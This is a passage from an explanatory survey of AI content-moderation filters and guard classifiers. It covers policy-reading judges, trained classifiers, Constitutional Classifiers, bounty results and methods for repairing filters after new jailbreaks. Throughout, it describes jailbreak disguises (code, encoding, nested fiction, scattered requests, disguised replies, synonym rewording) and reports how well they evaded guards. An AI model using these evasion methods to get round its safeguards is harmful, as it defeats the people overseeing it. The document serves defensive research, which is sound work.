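gpt-oss-safeguard handled exceptions very poorly when it read the whole policy. It did far better when it judged one rule at a time, partly because the researchers had already gathered the relevant context for each rule. An operator would have to gather that context too, and run about 29 checks per conversation instead of one.

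When policies consisted of separate rules, models often matched a keyword without checking who was speaking. GPT-5.5, for example, could treat a statement the chatbot had quoted or denied as the chatbot's own view. When policies had exceptions, a common mistake was to apply one because a single phrase seemed to fit, even though other details ruled it out. More reasoning hardly helped GPT-5.5 with separate rules but helped considerably with the harder policies.

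Zhang and colleagues' exceptions explicitly override other rules, but ordinary policies can contain unresolved conflicts. If the bank tells its assistant never to discuss another person's account and always to help registered carers, the policy doesn't determine what happens when a carer asks about a parent's balance. Someone writing rules for code to run has to choose an order or a priority, even if only by accident, but can overlook the conflict when writing in prose. The model may then resolve it differently from one conversation to the next.

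### Changes that should make no difference

Rewording a policy without changing its meaning should not change any verdicts. In tests from *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for content moderators, the effect of rewording varied greatly between models.

On prompts that test for excessive blocking, paraphrasing the policy cut Llama-3.1-8B's false positive rate from 97% to 49%, while Gemma-2-9B's barely changed, from 34% to 35%. Gemma's miss rate on an ethics test, however, rose from 6% to 46% when the researchers replaced the answer letters with "flag" and "do not flag".

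The order of the rules can also matter. When Li and colleagues shuffled them, models gave consistent verdicts in 66% to 89% of cases on average. DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%, while the version of Qwen3-4B that reasons first stayed at about 77%.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports more reassuring results. Two newer models received increasingly detailed versions of a policy, and 95% to 96% of their verdicts on random posts never changed. But most random posts are presumably harmless under any version, so this figure is weak evidence about borderline posts, where an edit is most likely to matter.

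Adding definitions to a policy can also improve a model's score without improving its judgment of individual cases. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how models treat slurs reclaimed by the groups they target, traces one such improvement to a model flagging less overall. An operator who counted only false alarms would have mistaken this for a successful edit.

Chakrabarti and colleagues used sensitivity to wording to find ambiguous phrases in a policy. They had a language model reword each draft, labelled the same content under both versions, and read only the items whose labels differed. They then rewrote the phrases that had caused the disagreements. *Case as Judge* (2026) avoids sensitivity to wording by storing past cases with their verdicts and deciding each new item by a vote among the most similar cases. Changing the policy then means relabelling cases, much like editing the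 stored examples of a similarity rule.

### Reviewing the reasoning

When a verdict is wrong, the operator can read the model's reasoning to find out which clause it misapplied. *ConsisGuard* (2026) distinguishes two faults that this review can uncover. The model may misapply the policy in its reasoning, or it may reason correctly and then give a verdict that contradicts that reasoning. Clearer policy wording may fix the first fault but is unlikely to fix the second.

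However, the written reasoning is not a reliable record. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy it was asked to apply. The reasoning may therefore cite a clause that isn't in the bank's policy.

### Content that misleads the judge

A language model that judges a text also reads any instructions in it. Mozilla.ai's setup for gpt-oss-safeguard puts the policy in the system message and the content in the user message. The system message should take priority over the user message, but the filter is safe from instructions in the content only if the model applies that priority.

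In one of OpenAI's tests in ordinary chat, the user tried to make the model produce a phrase that the system message had forbidden. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted 72.8% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the model it was built from, and the smaller one resisted 51.2% of the time, compared with 63.9%. The larger model was better than its original at keeping its system message secret, so the extra training didn't weaken it in every respect. OpenAI doesn't recommend these models for chat and reports no equivalent test for classification, where the model's task is to judge the user message, not obey it. The results still justify caution, because an attacker who can influence the guarded model's reply can influence what the safeguard model reads.

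CourtGuard retrieves policy passages by their similarity to the reply, so the reply's wording also helps determine which clauses the debaters see. If the bank adds an exception but the system doesn't retrieve it, the edit has no effect on that verdict.

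## A single classifier trained on labelled examples

People apply the policy when they label training examples as safe or unsafe, and the classifier learns what separates the two groups. It never receives the policy itself, so it can't misinterpret it. OpenAI describes this process as inferring the policy from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones.

### Learning a boundary from labels

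For each example, the classifier produces a probability p that the text is unsafe. If the label y is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, the usual penalty for a wrong answer is the binary cross-entropy,

BCE(y, p) = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

which is near zero when the classifier is confident and right, and very large when it is confident and wrong. The training program then shifts the classifier's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over many thousands of examples.

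Nothing in this process checks that the classifier has learned the policy itself. Suppose the bank labels several thousand replies by whether they give investment advice, and nearly all the advice concerns shares. The classifier could score well by flagging any reply that mentions shares. It would then block an explanation of what a share is and allow a recommendation to buy gold.

Classifiers often generalise to topics that their training examples left out. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a guard trained without examples from four randomly chosen risk topics, which still recognised prompts on those topics as unsafe. A list of text patterns with no entries for those topics would have caught such prompts only by chance.

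Classifiers have more trouble with new disguises than with new topics. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Llama Guard, Meta's open safety classifier, on 100 harmful prompts. It caught 72% of them in plain English, 50% when they were wrapped in a template, 20% when they were hidden in program code and 12% when they were encoded.

Developers who know about such gaps can fill them with a few more training examples. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports on a classifier for prompt injections, which are attempts to slip instructions into the text that a model reads. It caught 533 of 811 attacks and wrongly flagged 24 of 418 harmless prompts. In repeated runs, every attack it missed was of a kind absent from its training data. Adding 24 examples of the missing kinds raised its accuracy from about 75% to 96.5%.

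### What "monolithic" adds

A single classifier uses the same parameters for every category, so a training step that corrects one verdict can change others. A toy version of the bank's classifier illustrates this using only two features: whether a reply discusses a card and whether it contains a run of number words. It starts from −3, adds 1 if the reply discusses a card and 0 if it contains a run of number words, and converts the total z into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^−z). The bank blocks any reply with a probability above 0.5.

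Attackers now get the assistant to spell out a card number, and the classifier scores that reply at only 0.12. The bank labels the reply unsafe and runs one training step. With the cross-entropy penalty, the step raises the baseline and the weight of each feature present by the learning rate times (1 − p), where p is the classifier's score. With a deliberately large learning rate of 2, each rises by 2 × (1 − 0.12) = 1.76.

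| Reply | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| A card number in words (the attack) | 0.12 | 0.96 |
| The helpline number in words | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| "Your new card is in the post." | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| "Our branch is closed on Sundays." | 0.05 | 0.22 |

The classifier now blocks the attack, but also two harmless replies. The bank's coded rule against eight number words in a row also blocked the first of these, but it could not have blocked the reply about the new card. Real training takes smaller steps and includes harmless examples that counteract these weight changes. But a real classifier has millions or billions of parameters with no labels such as "discusses a card", so the bank can't work out in advance which verdicts will change.

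Other designs keep the safety categories separate. *MOSAIC* (2026) stores each one in its own small learned module, inside the main model instead of a filter. When a third category was added to a model with two, the share of harmful requests it resisted fell only from 99.8% to 99.4%, and it refused fewer harmless ones.

Shared parameters also help, because a classifier can reuse what it has learned. *Llama Guard* (2023) reports that the first version of Meta's guard needed only 20% of a new dataset to do about as well as a general model trained on all of it, even though the dataset sorted content differently.

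Earlier training can also interfere with a new task that classifies similar inputs differently. In *Latent Taxonomies* (2026), researchers taught language models one way of grouping a set of names and then a conflicting way. The models gradually forgot the first grouping and learned the second less well than a fresh model would have. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), researchers used a classifier trained on general content safety to look for instructions hidden in data such as emails. It raised false alarms on their harmless test set, which consisted of spam. They blame the earlier training, which had probably covered similar text, and recommend training on the narrow task alone.

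This suggests that an existing classifier may be harder to update for a new policy than for new attacks. When new attacks appear, the old labels are still correct and the classifier needs more of them, whereas a policy change makes some of what it has learned wrong.

### Forgetting and regression testing

A model trained on new data can lose some of what it learned before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Yang and colleagues looked for it in a small guard model that they updated on ten kinds of jailbreak. After each update, they retested the guard on 954 ordinary prompts, 640 of them unsafe. When the update could change every parameter, the guard's F1 on these prompts was 0.80. When they used LoRA, a method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small add-on, F1 was 0.85, about the same as before the updates. Both versions caught nearly all the new jailbreaks.

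The fully retrained guard's lower score may mean that it learned to block almost everything, which would be worse than mild forgetting. This could have happened because the updates used only jailbreaks. A filter that blocked all 954 prompts would also have an F1 of 0.80, from a recall of 1 and a precision of 640/954. The jailbreak test could not have detected such overblocking because it contained no harmless prompts.

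*Membrane* (2026) has clearer evidence of the same problem. It trained Llama Guard 3 on examples of several kinds of jailbreak, then tested it on a kind it hadn't seen. The trained classifier let through only 0.2% of those attacks. *Membrane* also tested the classifier on XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, two public collections of harmless prompts that look harmful, though XSTest also includes some plainly harmful ones.

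| Llama Guard 3 | Harmful XSTest prompts blocked | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Harmless OR-Bench-Hard prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.0% | 2.8% | 18.7% |
| Retrained and tested on the same kinds of attack | 92.9% | 4.4% | 30.4% |
| Retrained, then tested on an unseen kind | 97.6% | 23.0% | 85.1% |

The last version catches more harmful prompts than any earlier one, but it has lost much of its ability to recognise harmless ones. It seems to have become stricter about everything instead of learning to recognise attacks. These updates used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model, so training only an add-on doesn't reliably prevent the problem. Membrane stores each lesson as a separate entry instead of retraining, so its developers had a reason to look for retraining's weaknesses, but they found these on prompts that other people had written.

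Forgetting can also make a guard too lenient. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, trained three guard models on 2,000 harmless instruction-following examples unrelated to safety. The attack success rate against one of them, WildGuard, rose from 9.2% to 17.1%. The rate rose in 11 of 22 categories of harm, including from 10% to 40% for malware, but fell from 10% to zero for fraud. Judging by the percentages, each category probably had only 10 to 16 prompts, so the category figures are rough. Few operators would train a guard on such data alone, but the experiment shows that new data can weaken a guard even when none of it is mislabelled.

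The usual safeguard is regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after every change to check whether anything got worse. A classifier's tests should include past attacks, grouped by kind, and plenty of harmless text. Sharma and colleagues recommend such tests because a new version can look better overall while becoming much more vulnerable to one type of jailbreak. A coded rule needs regression tests too, but its author can tell which texts it can affect.

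The simplest way to reduce forgetting during training is to mix old examples with the new ones. *Toxicity Detection towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations* (2024) describes a variation for a detector of toxic text that must keep up with new ways of altering words. The method stores some old examples and penalises the updated model for representing them differently from before. An operator can also train a new classifier from scratch on all the data. This avoids forgetting, but each repair then requires a full training run.

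### How Constitutional Classifiers turn rules into examples

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers don't fit neatly into either design. They begin with written rules that anyone can read and edit, and end as trained models with shared parameters. Sharma and colleagues built the first generation in five steps:

1. **Writing the rules.** The team writes a constitution, which lists kinds of harmful and harmless content. In the version for chemical weapons, the harmful list includes obtaining restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes the chemistry of cooking. The harmless list also includes counterfeiting money and phishing, since this filter's only job is to stop chemical weapons.
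2. **Generating examples.** A language model without safety training writes requests in each category and then answers them. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. **Varying the examples.** Programs and language models translate, paraphrase and disguise the examples, sometimes in several ways at once. The meaning stays the same, so the label does too.
4. **Automated red teaming.** Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Here a language model reads descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and writes new attacks for the training data.
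5. **Fine-tuning.** The team trains one language model to judge prompts and another to judge replies, using the generated examples and a pool of ordinary harmless text.

The team left the fourth step out of the later chemical-weapons classifiers because the supposedly harmless examples it produced were too close to the forbidden categories and blurred the boundary.

Without examples generated from the harmless list, the classifiers became much worse at stopping jailbreaks, even though they still had the pool of ordinary text. The team sets thresholds by how much harmless traffic the classifiers refuse. If a classifier gives high scores to harmless chemistry questions, the threshold has to rise, and more attacks get through.

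### Training a filter to judge unfinished replies

The output classifier has to decide whether to stop a reply before it has seen the end. Its training examples, however, have just one label for the whole reply. Sharma and colleagues handle this by making it predict that final label after every token. For a reply of T tokens with label y, the training minimises

L = λ · L_text + Σ BCE(y, p_k), summed over k = 1, …, T.

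Here p_k is the classifier's estimated probability, after the first k tokens, that the full reply is harmful. L_text is the standard penalty for predicting the next token badly, which keeps the model from drifting too far from ordinary language modelling. The number λ sets how much L_text counts.

There are two obvious ways to define p_k. If z_k is the classifier's raw score at token k and σ is the function that turns a score into a probability, p_k could be σ(z_k), or it could be the highest probability so far. The second option matches how the filter works in use, because a reply that has been stopped stays stopped. But then only the highest-scoring token affects each update, which can make training unstable. The team therefore used a mixture,

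p_k = (1 − ω) · σ(z_k) + ω · max σ(z_j), with the maximum taken over j ≤ k,

and raised ω gradually from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

A filter is of little use if it stops a reply after the harmful part, so the team also checked where the output classifier cut replies off. In a test with 10,000 outputs from jailbreak attempts, only 117 of the replies it cut off were already harmful at that point.

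### What attackers managed against the first generation

Anthropic ran a bounty programme against its prototype, the version that refused about 44% of traffic. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and gave them ten forbidden questions about weapons. A jailbreak that got answers to all ten could earn up to $15,000. The team estimates that participants spent 4,720 hours on the programme (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417), and so describes the effort as more than 3,000 hours.

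None of the 113 submitted jailbreaks got the model to answer all ten questions, even at half the detail of an unguarded model. At full detail, none got answers to more than five. The better attempts mostly reworded questions until they looked innocent, or drew out very long answers that covered many points on the marking scheme. Sharma and colleagues conclude that these participants mainly beat the grading rather than the filter. That is plausible, but the prototype's strictness probably helped it a lot, so the result is weak evidence of how well a usable filter would work.

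The later chemical-weapons classifiers, which the team built from a smaller model, were usable. With them, the system refused over 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. The held-out set contained 5,681 attempts that used techniques missing from the training variations. The classifiers did far better than Llama Guard did against unfamiliar disguises. The wide range of training variations probably helped, since the team found that adding more generally improved the classifiers. But the team also designed this test, and the bounty hunters never attacked this version.

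Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in the team's sample of 5,000 real conversations, and the filter used 23.7% more compute. Its errors were concentrated in difficult chemistry. It wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam-style test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes, so the mistakes seem to be partly due to the classifier's limited ability in chemistry.

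The team also tried starting from models already trained to be harmless, and these made worse classifiers than models without that training. They suspect that a model taught to treat all talk of explosives as harmful has trouble learning a rule that covers only chemical weapons. This is the same kind of interference as in the conflicting groupings above.

### The second generation

Cunningham and colleagues, in their work on the second generation, describe two weaknesses that further testing found in the first design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through a long, innocent-looking prompt for the model to reassemble. They could also exploit the weakness described earlier by having the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent when read without the prompt.

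These tricks make the guarded model less useful to the attacker. One such attack cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA questions from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%. The difference is worrying because it suggests attackers could find a version that reduces accuracy less.

The team's remedy, the exchange check, required no special training method. It used the same kind of classifier the team already used for prompts, but let it read the reply as well. More examples of disguised replies might have helped the old output filter somewhat. But the designers had to change the classifier's input, because no amount of labelled data can teach a classifier to tell a disguised reply from a cooking tip if the two look identical without their prompts.

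Testers then attacked this system and two later versions that use less compute. The two-stage version screens exchanges with a small classifier first, and the final version uses the activation probe for that step. A vulnerability counts as serious if it produces at least half-detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries by testers | Compute, relative to the older pair | Real traffic refused |
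|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output checks | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange check | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

If the first two systems had the same true rate of vulnerabilities, the exchange check would still have had two or fewer vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. Combining all three newer systems gives better evidence. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in about 993,000 queries, less than half the older rate. However, the team changed some of the questions and the rewards between rounds, so the rounds aren't fully comparable.

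Attackers also needed longer to beat the exchange check. Four jailbreaks against the older pair drew answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail, and attackers took 27 hours on average to find a serious vulnerability in that system. Only one jailbreak drew answers to all eight questions against the exchange check, and it took 100 hours.

Bounty hunters spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. This is encouraging, but a bounty programme only shows what its participants can do in the time they choose to spend. Bounty hunters also found no jailbreak that got the two-stage version to answer all the questions in full detail, but expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Cunningham and colleagues report no comparable expert result for the final version.

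The compute savings also depend on the baseline. The final version uses about one-fortieth of the compute of the exchange check, which used the most of any system, and about one twenty-ninth of that of the older pair. Its refusal rate is 0.05%, compared with 0.073% for the team's rebuilt version of the older pair. The figure reported for the first generation was 0.38 percentage points, so most of the apparent improvement since then came from something other than the new design, such as different rules or thresholds.

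The probe's training corrects a flaw in the earlier formula. That formula punishes the classifier for calling the opening of a harmful reply harmless, even if the opening really is harmless. The new method first averages the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger a block. If z̄_t is the averaged score at token t, that token's share of the total penalty is

w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s / τ), summed over all the scored tokens s,

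where τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. Tokens with low scores count for almost nothing, so the probe can treat an innocent opening as innocent and still react strongly when harmful content begins.

However, the probe reads the internal numbers of one model, so Anthropic would have to train another probe whenever it replaced that model. The older classifiers read only text and could in principle guard any model.

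### Whether such a system is declarative

The constitution is a declarative rule set, but no program reads it when a user sends a message. The filter that runs is a single classifier, and editing the constitution does not change the classifier's verdicts until someone retrains it.

Suppose Anthropic wants the classifier to allow a certain kind of question about pesticides. A team member can add a line to the harmless list in a minute, but the team must then generate and vary new examples, retrain the classifier, reset its thresholds and rerun the regression tests. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues found categories that the classifier refused too often, added them to the harmless list and retrained the classifier, which reduced false positives.

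This is still easier than collecting and labelling thousands of examples by hand, and the team says it could fix weaknesses quickly during development without that work. The written rules also make it easier to see what the classifier was supposed to learn, but they don't guarantee that it did. The chemical-weapons constitution lists explaining school chemistry as harmless, yet the classifier flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU.

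The constitution is most useful when the policy changes, because the new rule can be written into it directly. It helped much less against the attacks that led to the second generation, because the rules already forbade the content that attackers were getting.

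## Does an editable rule stop a new attack?

People who favour editable rules usually argue that when a new attack appears, the owner of a rule set only has to change a line, while the owner of a classifier has to collect examples and retrain. The argument needs four premises:

1. Someone can edit a rule at once.
2. The edited rule can describe the new attack.
3. The edited rule also catches variants of that attack.
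4. The edit leaves the filter's other verdicts alone.

The bank's rule against number words satisfied the first two premises but not the others. It would miss a card number spelled out in German, and it blocked a harmless helpline number. A broader rule would catch more variants but also block more harmless replies.

The same trade-off appears in *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026), which presents a defence for AI agents. After each batch of failures, a language model writes new text patterns for the commands an agent may run. The model is instructed to describe the dangerous action rather than the folder where it took place, because harmless tasks use the same folders. It must also narrow any pattern that would match a harmless task, which leaves attackers more room for variants.

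### Attack change and policy change

A filter may need updating for two reasons. Attackers may find a new way to get content that the policy already forbids (an attack change), or the operator may change what the policy forbids (a policy change).

Let P(x) be the share of traffic that consists of exchange x, f(x) the correct verdict under the policy (1 for forbidden, 0 for allowed) and g(x) the filter's verdict. The filter's error rate is

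E = Σ P(x) · [g(x) ≠ f(x)], summed over all x,

where the bracket equals 1 if the filter is wrong about x and 0 if it is right. An attack change replaces P with P′ and leaves f alone. A policy change replaces f with f′. Machine-learning researchers call a change in P alone covariate shift, and a change in f concept drift.

After a policy change, the operator knows where f and f′ differ because it has just decided the difference. If the online shop makes order numbers confidential, it can write "no reply may contain an order number", and that sentence states the whole difference. Editing the rule is therefore a quick and direct way to handle a policy change, provided that whatever enforces the rule follows the new wording. Code does, but a language model may not, as Li and colleagues found when they deleted rules. A classifier has to unlearn part of what it learned from its old labels.

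After an attack change, the operator has no such sentence to write. The filter was already wrong about certain rare exchanges, and attackers have made those exchanges more common. Suppose a filter misses 2% of plain harmful exchanges and 80% of disguised ones. If 1% of harmful exchanges are disguised, the filter misses 2.8% of all harmful exchanges. If half are disguised, it misses 41%, although neither the filter nor the policy has changed.

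The operator sees a few of the disguised exchanges and has to infer what the rest look like. If the new rule covers only those few, attackers can get past it with a small change, and writing it quickly will have helped little. The value of editable rules against new attacks depends mostly on whether an edit also catches variants.

In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a guard run by the security company Sangfor and distinguish jailbreaks that are new in form from harms that are new in content. New content is harder to classify because it includes both newly regulated topics, which are policy changes, and harms that the operator never wanted but that the guard's training left out. For example, one bank found that the guard was letting through requests for help with gambling. In either case, an operator with a written policy can add a line, while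 a classifier needs new examples.

### Testing repairs on altered attacks

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, November 2024) seems to contain the first direct comparison of text patterns and retrained classifiers as fixes for new attacks. Its benchmark, RapidResponseBench, uses six attack strategies, including hiding a request inside a harmless-looking task, steering a conversation gradually towards a forbidden topic, and encoding the request.

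The researchers ran the strategies on three separate sets of 100 harmful requests. The first set supplied the examples that the defender saw. The second tested the repair against the same strategies, and the third tested it against altered versions, such as ones with a different code or an extra disguise. Llama Guard 2 checked the user's prompts to each of the guarded models, which were GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

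The defender saw as few as one successful attack per strategy. A language model then tried 1,000 times per strategy to write variants that applied the same trick to other harmful requests. Five repair methods learned from the results.

| Repair | How it works |
|---|---|
| Text patterns | Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a pattern for each attack and variant, and any match blocks the prompt |
| Retrained guard | Llama Guard 2 trains on the attacks, the variants and an equal number of harmless prompts |
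| Embedding classifier | A small classifier trains on vectors that represent the prompts |
| Examples for the guard | Llama Guard 2 reads the five most similar stored attacks before it judges a prompt |
| Safety reminder | The system adds a reminder, written for a similar attack, to the end of the user's prompt |

After one example of each attack strategy, the retrained guard cut the success rate of those strategies by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions by a factor of more than 15. An attack that had worked half the time would then work less than once in 480 tries, and an altered version less than once in 30.

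Text patterns also cut the success of the same strategies more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effect than the retrained guard when the attacks changed. The embedding classifier also lost much more than the retrained guard, so training on examples does not by itself guarantee good coverage. The guard that read stored examples held up better against altered attacks than the text patterns or the embedding classifier. *SoK* (2025), a survey of guardrails, draws a similar contrast between rules, which may fail on attacks that depart from known patterns, and trained models, which generalise better.

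Much of the retrained guard's advantage came from training on the variants. When it trained only on repeated copies of the observed attacks, attackers succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over the same and altered strategies. Training on all the variants cut that to about 1.3%. For text patterns, the variants only roughly halved the success rate, probably because each added pattern describes only one text, while the guard can learn what the variants have in common.

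This procedure also makes rules less attractive, because a list with one pattern for nearly every variant could run to thousands of entries, and few people would want to maintain it by hand. An expert who understood an attack might write one broader pattern instead. Peng and colleagues did not test that, so their result applies to patterns that a 2024 model wrote from individual examples.

All five repairs made the system refuse more ordinary prompts from WildChat, by margins that the researchers consider acceptable. The retrained guard added the fewest refusals, but the comparison favoured it because the researchers reset its threshold after training to keep refusals at their old level, and they also took its harmless training examples from WildChat. WildChat also contains few harmless prompts that look harmful, so a test on it could easily miss the kind of overblocking that occurred with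 a retrained guard in the Membrane experiment.

The researchers chose this benchmark's altered attacks in advance, so the attackers never responded to the repair. The benchmark also covers only filters that check prompts, and none of its five repairs rewrites a plain-English policy. The researchers warn that people who know how a defender makes repairs may design attacks around the method. According to *Rapid Poison* (2026), someone who can tamper with the example attacks can make the retrained guard block a harmless subject.

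### Rules that describe the disguise

A plain-English rule can describe an attack's method and leave a language model to recognise it. Hu and Hooi (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, built a system that writes such rules for itself. It starts with none and handles each request in four steps:

1. A language model names the disguise in the request, if it finds one.
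2. The system retrieves up to two rules for that disguise and decides whether to answer normally, refuse gently or refuse outright.
3. The guarded model replies under that instruction.
4. A language model scores the reply for harm from 1 to 10. If the score is 7 or more and the request appeared to use a disguise, it writes a rule for that disguise.

The system is not strictly a filter, because its rules change the guarded model's instructions and do not block its output. But it does test whether one written rule can cover many attacks. One rule tells the model to refuse when a request uses layers of fictional characters to obtain harmful instructions. The system wrote this rule after a request about breaking into software, and the rule later stopped a request about giving children access to firearms.

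The table shows how often attacks succeeded, as judged by a separate language model.

| Disguise | Qwen2.5-7B, no defence | Qwen2.5-7B, with rules | Gemini 3 Flash, no defence | Gemini 3 Flash, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of fiction | 14.6% | 3.5% | 25.7% | 0.1% |
| Program code | 57.0% | 1.4% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| Rewriting inside a harmless task | 27.0% | 1.1% | 28.5% | 0.1% |
| Reversed text | 30.4% | 0.4% | 10.3% | 0.1% |

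These rates include the early attacks that succeeded before the system had written any rules. On Gemini, attack success fell to almost zero after the first 20 requests. The 0.1% figures need some caution because they cannot come from one run on the full test collection of 520 requests, where a single success would be 0.19%.

Each run used one kind of disguise throughout, with a new topic each time. The results therefore resemble the unaltered half of RapidResponseBench. They show that a rule carries over to new topics, but not that it still works when the disguise changes. Hu and Hooi state that the system also withstood an attack combining several disguises, but they give no success rates for it.

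The stored rules may also account for less of the protection than the table suggests. The researchers ran the same attacks against Qwen2.5-7B with AegisLLM, another defence built from several language models. AegisLLM keeps no rules from one request to the next, yet it let through only 1% to 4% of the attacks. Language models that examine each request afresh can evidently stop most of these attacks without a list of past ones, much as the GPT-4o judge did most of the filtering in Slater's system.

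Adding rules also changed verdicts that should have stayed the same. On harmless prompts that look harmful, the refusal rate was 3.6% with no rules and 9.6% once the system had collected rules for all four disguises, although the paper's abstract says that refusals did not increase. Hu and Hooi blame the step that names the disguise, which misclassifies phrases such as "kill a process" as attacks. But that error can cause a refusal only once the memory holds a rule for it to trigger, so the growing rule list was at least part of the cause.

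### A store of past attacks

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores about 2,400 jailbreak prompts, summaries of 30 research papers on attack strategies, and about 900 replies that jailbreaks have produced. The system first compares a user's prompt with the stored prompts. If none is close enough, a language model checks the prompt against the summaries. A prompt that passes goes to the guarded model, and the system compares the reply with the stored replies. If it catches an attack only at this last stage, it adds the prompt to its store.

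When guarding ChatGLM3-6B, the system caught 93.1% of jailbreaks from the prompt alone and 93.9% overall, compared with 72.0% for Llama Guard 4. It wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts, while Llama Guard 4 flagged 0.1%. Checking a prompt took nearly seven seconds on average.

The high detection rate is weak evidence that the system can detect new attacks, because the stored prompts include ones made with several of the attack methods in the test, and the summaries cover papers that introduced those methods. Chang and colleagues ran a more relevant experiment in which the system started with an empty store and learned only from its own misses. Its detection rate using the prompt alone rose from 3.3% to 80% after about 90 attacks.

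The system needed only a few stored prompts to catch nearly all attacks that reuse a fixed template, because their wording varies little. It learned much more slowly against methods in which another language model keeps rewording the prompt. Even with a full store, it caught only 70% to 91% of those attacks, depending on the method and the guarded model.

The researchers also tried to get past the store by replacing words with synonyms, for up to 20 rounds, until a prompt no longer resembled any stored one. This worked for 232 of 1,440 prompts, but the check against strategy summaries stopped all but 48 of those, and only 20 produced a harmful answer. The rewording seems to have weakened the attacks as well as hidden them, since more of the original prompts had succeeded. The researchers reworded prompts only to avoid resembling the stored ones, so an attacker who also tried to avoid matching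 the summaries might do better.

### Retraining against an attacker that adapts

*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier against an attacker that kept changing. The attacker was a program that collected ways to disguise prompts from public sources, recombined them and revised those that failed, expanding its pool from 50 disguises to 200. It could apply up to three to one prompt. The classifier started as Qwen3Guard, an open safety model with 8 billion parameters, and went through 20 rounds of training with 500 examples each. Half the examples were plain prompts, and half were disguised versions the attacker made to fool the current classifier. Nine in ten examples were harmless.

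The final guard caught an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts across nine test collections, compared with 84.7% for the original Qwen3Guard. The researchers also trained a guard on a fixed set of the same number of examples, all from the final attacker, and it caught 89.6%. Some of the gain therefore came from making each round's examples against the current version of the guard.

They also kept some families of attack out of training. A guard saved when the attacker's pool held 50 disguises let through 54% of these unfamiliar attacks, and one saved when it held 200 let through 26%. When the pool stayed at 50 throughout, the guard trained against it still let through 49%. As in RapidResponseBench, a wider range of examples helped the classifier stop attacks it had not seen.

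A classifier that stops training has no such protection. The attacker with 150 disguises beat the guard from the 50-disguise stage on 84% of harmful requests. The full attacker beat the original Qwen3Guard on 99.7% of the requests in one collection and needed fewer than three tries on average. These rates count any success within 60 tries per request, so they are not comparable with the 26% above, which comes from a fixed set of prompts.

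Harmless training examples were essential to keep the guard from blocking harmless prompts. The finished guard allowed 80% of a collection of harmless prompts about sensitive topics. A version trained without disguised harmless prompts allowed 59%, and one trained without any harmless prompts allowed 25%. Both of these versions caught more attacks than the finished guard, perhaps only because they blocked more of everything.

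### When an attack matches no stored rule

Ming and colleagues argue that rule-based repair misses new forms of attack because they match none of the rules the system has accumulated. They see a similar weakness in storing past attacks, since a system can store an attack only after encountering it, and the stored copy is of little help in recognizing variants.

They propose retraining instead. A language model extracts the rewriting steps from examples of a new technique, then applies them to existing harmful and harmless requests. The resulting training data covers ten categories of harm, even if the examples covered only one. The harmless requests teach the guard not to block a request just because it takes the new form.

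The objection is correct about text patterns. Chang and colleagues' store caught only 3.3% of attacks when it was empty. But retraining also begins with attacks that somebody has noticed. Ming and colleagues' system needs at least 30 examples of a technique before it starts, while Hu and Hooi's can write a rule after one successful attack. With either method, the earliest attacks get through unless the existing filter stops them.

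A good classifier is more likely than a list of patterns to stop new attacks. The final DARWIN guard blocked 74% of attacks from families excluded from its training. A language model reading a policy may have a similar advantage, since it can recognise some tricks that nobody has described to it. AegisLLM's results without stored rules suggest this, although its models may have learned about these published attacks in training.

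Another problem with the objection is that a rule can describe forbidden content, such as "no reply may reveal a card number in any form", instead of describing attacks. That rule still applies when someone uses a new jailbreak to get a card number. The jailbreak can succeed only if the system enforcing the rule fails to recognise the number, so the operator may need to improve how the system recognises card numbers rather than add another rule.

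### Whether output filters are less exposed

Attackers can phrase a prompt in endless ways to get the same forbidden content, and that content may look much the same whichever prompt produced it. If so, a new attack hardly changes the replies, and an output filter should need fewer repairs than a prompt filter. RapidResponseBench tests only prompt filters, so its results can't show whether this is true.

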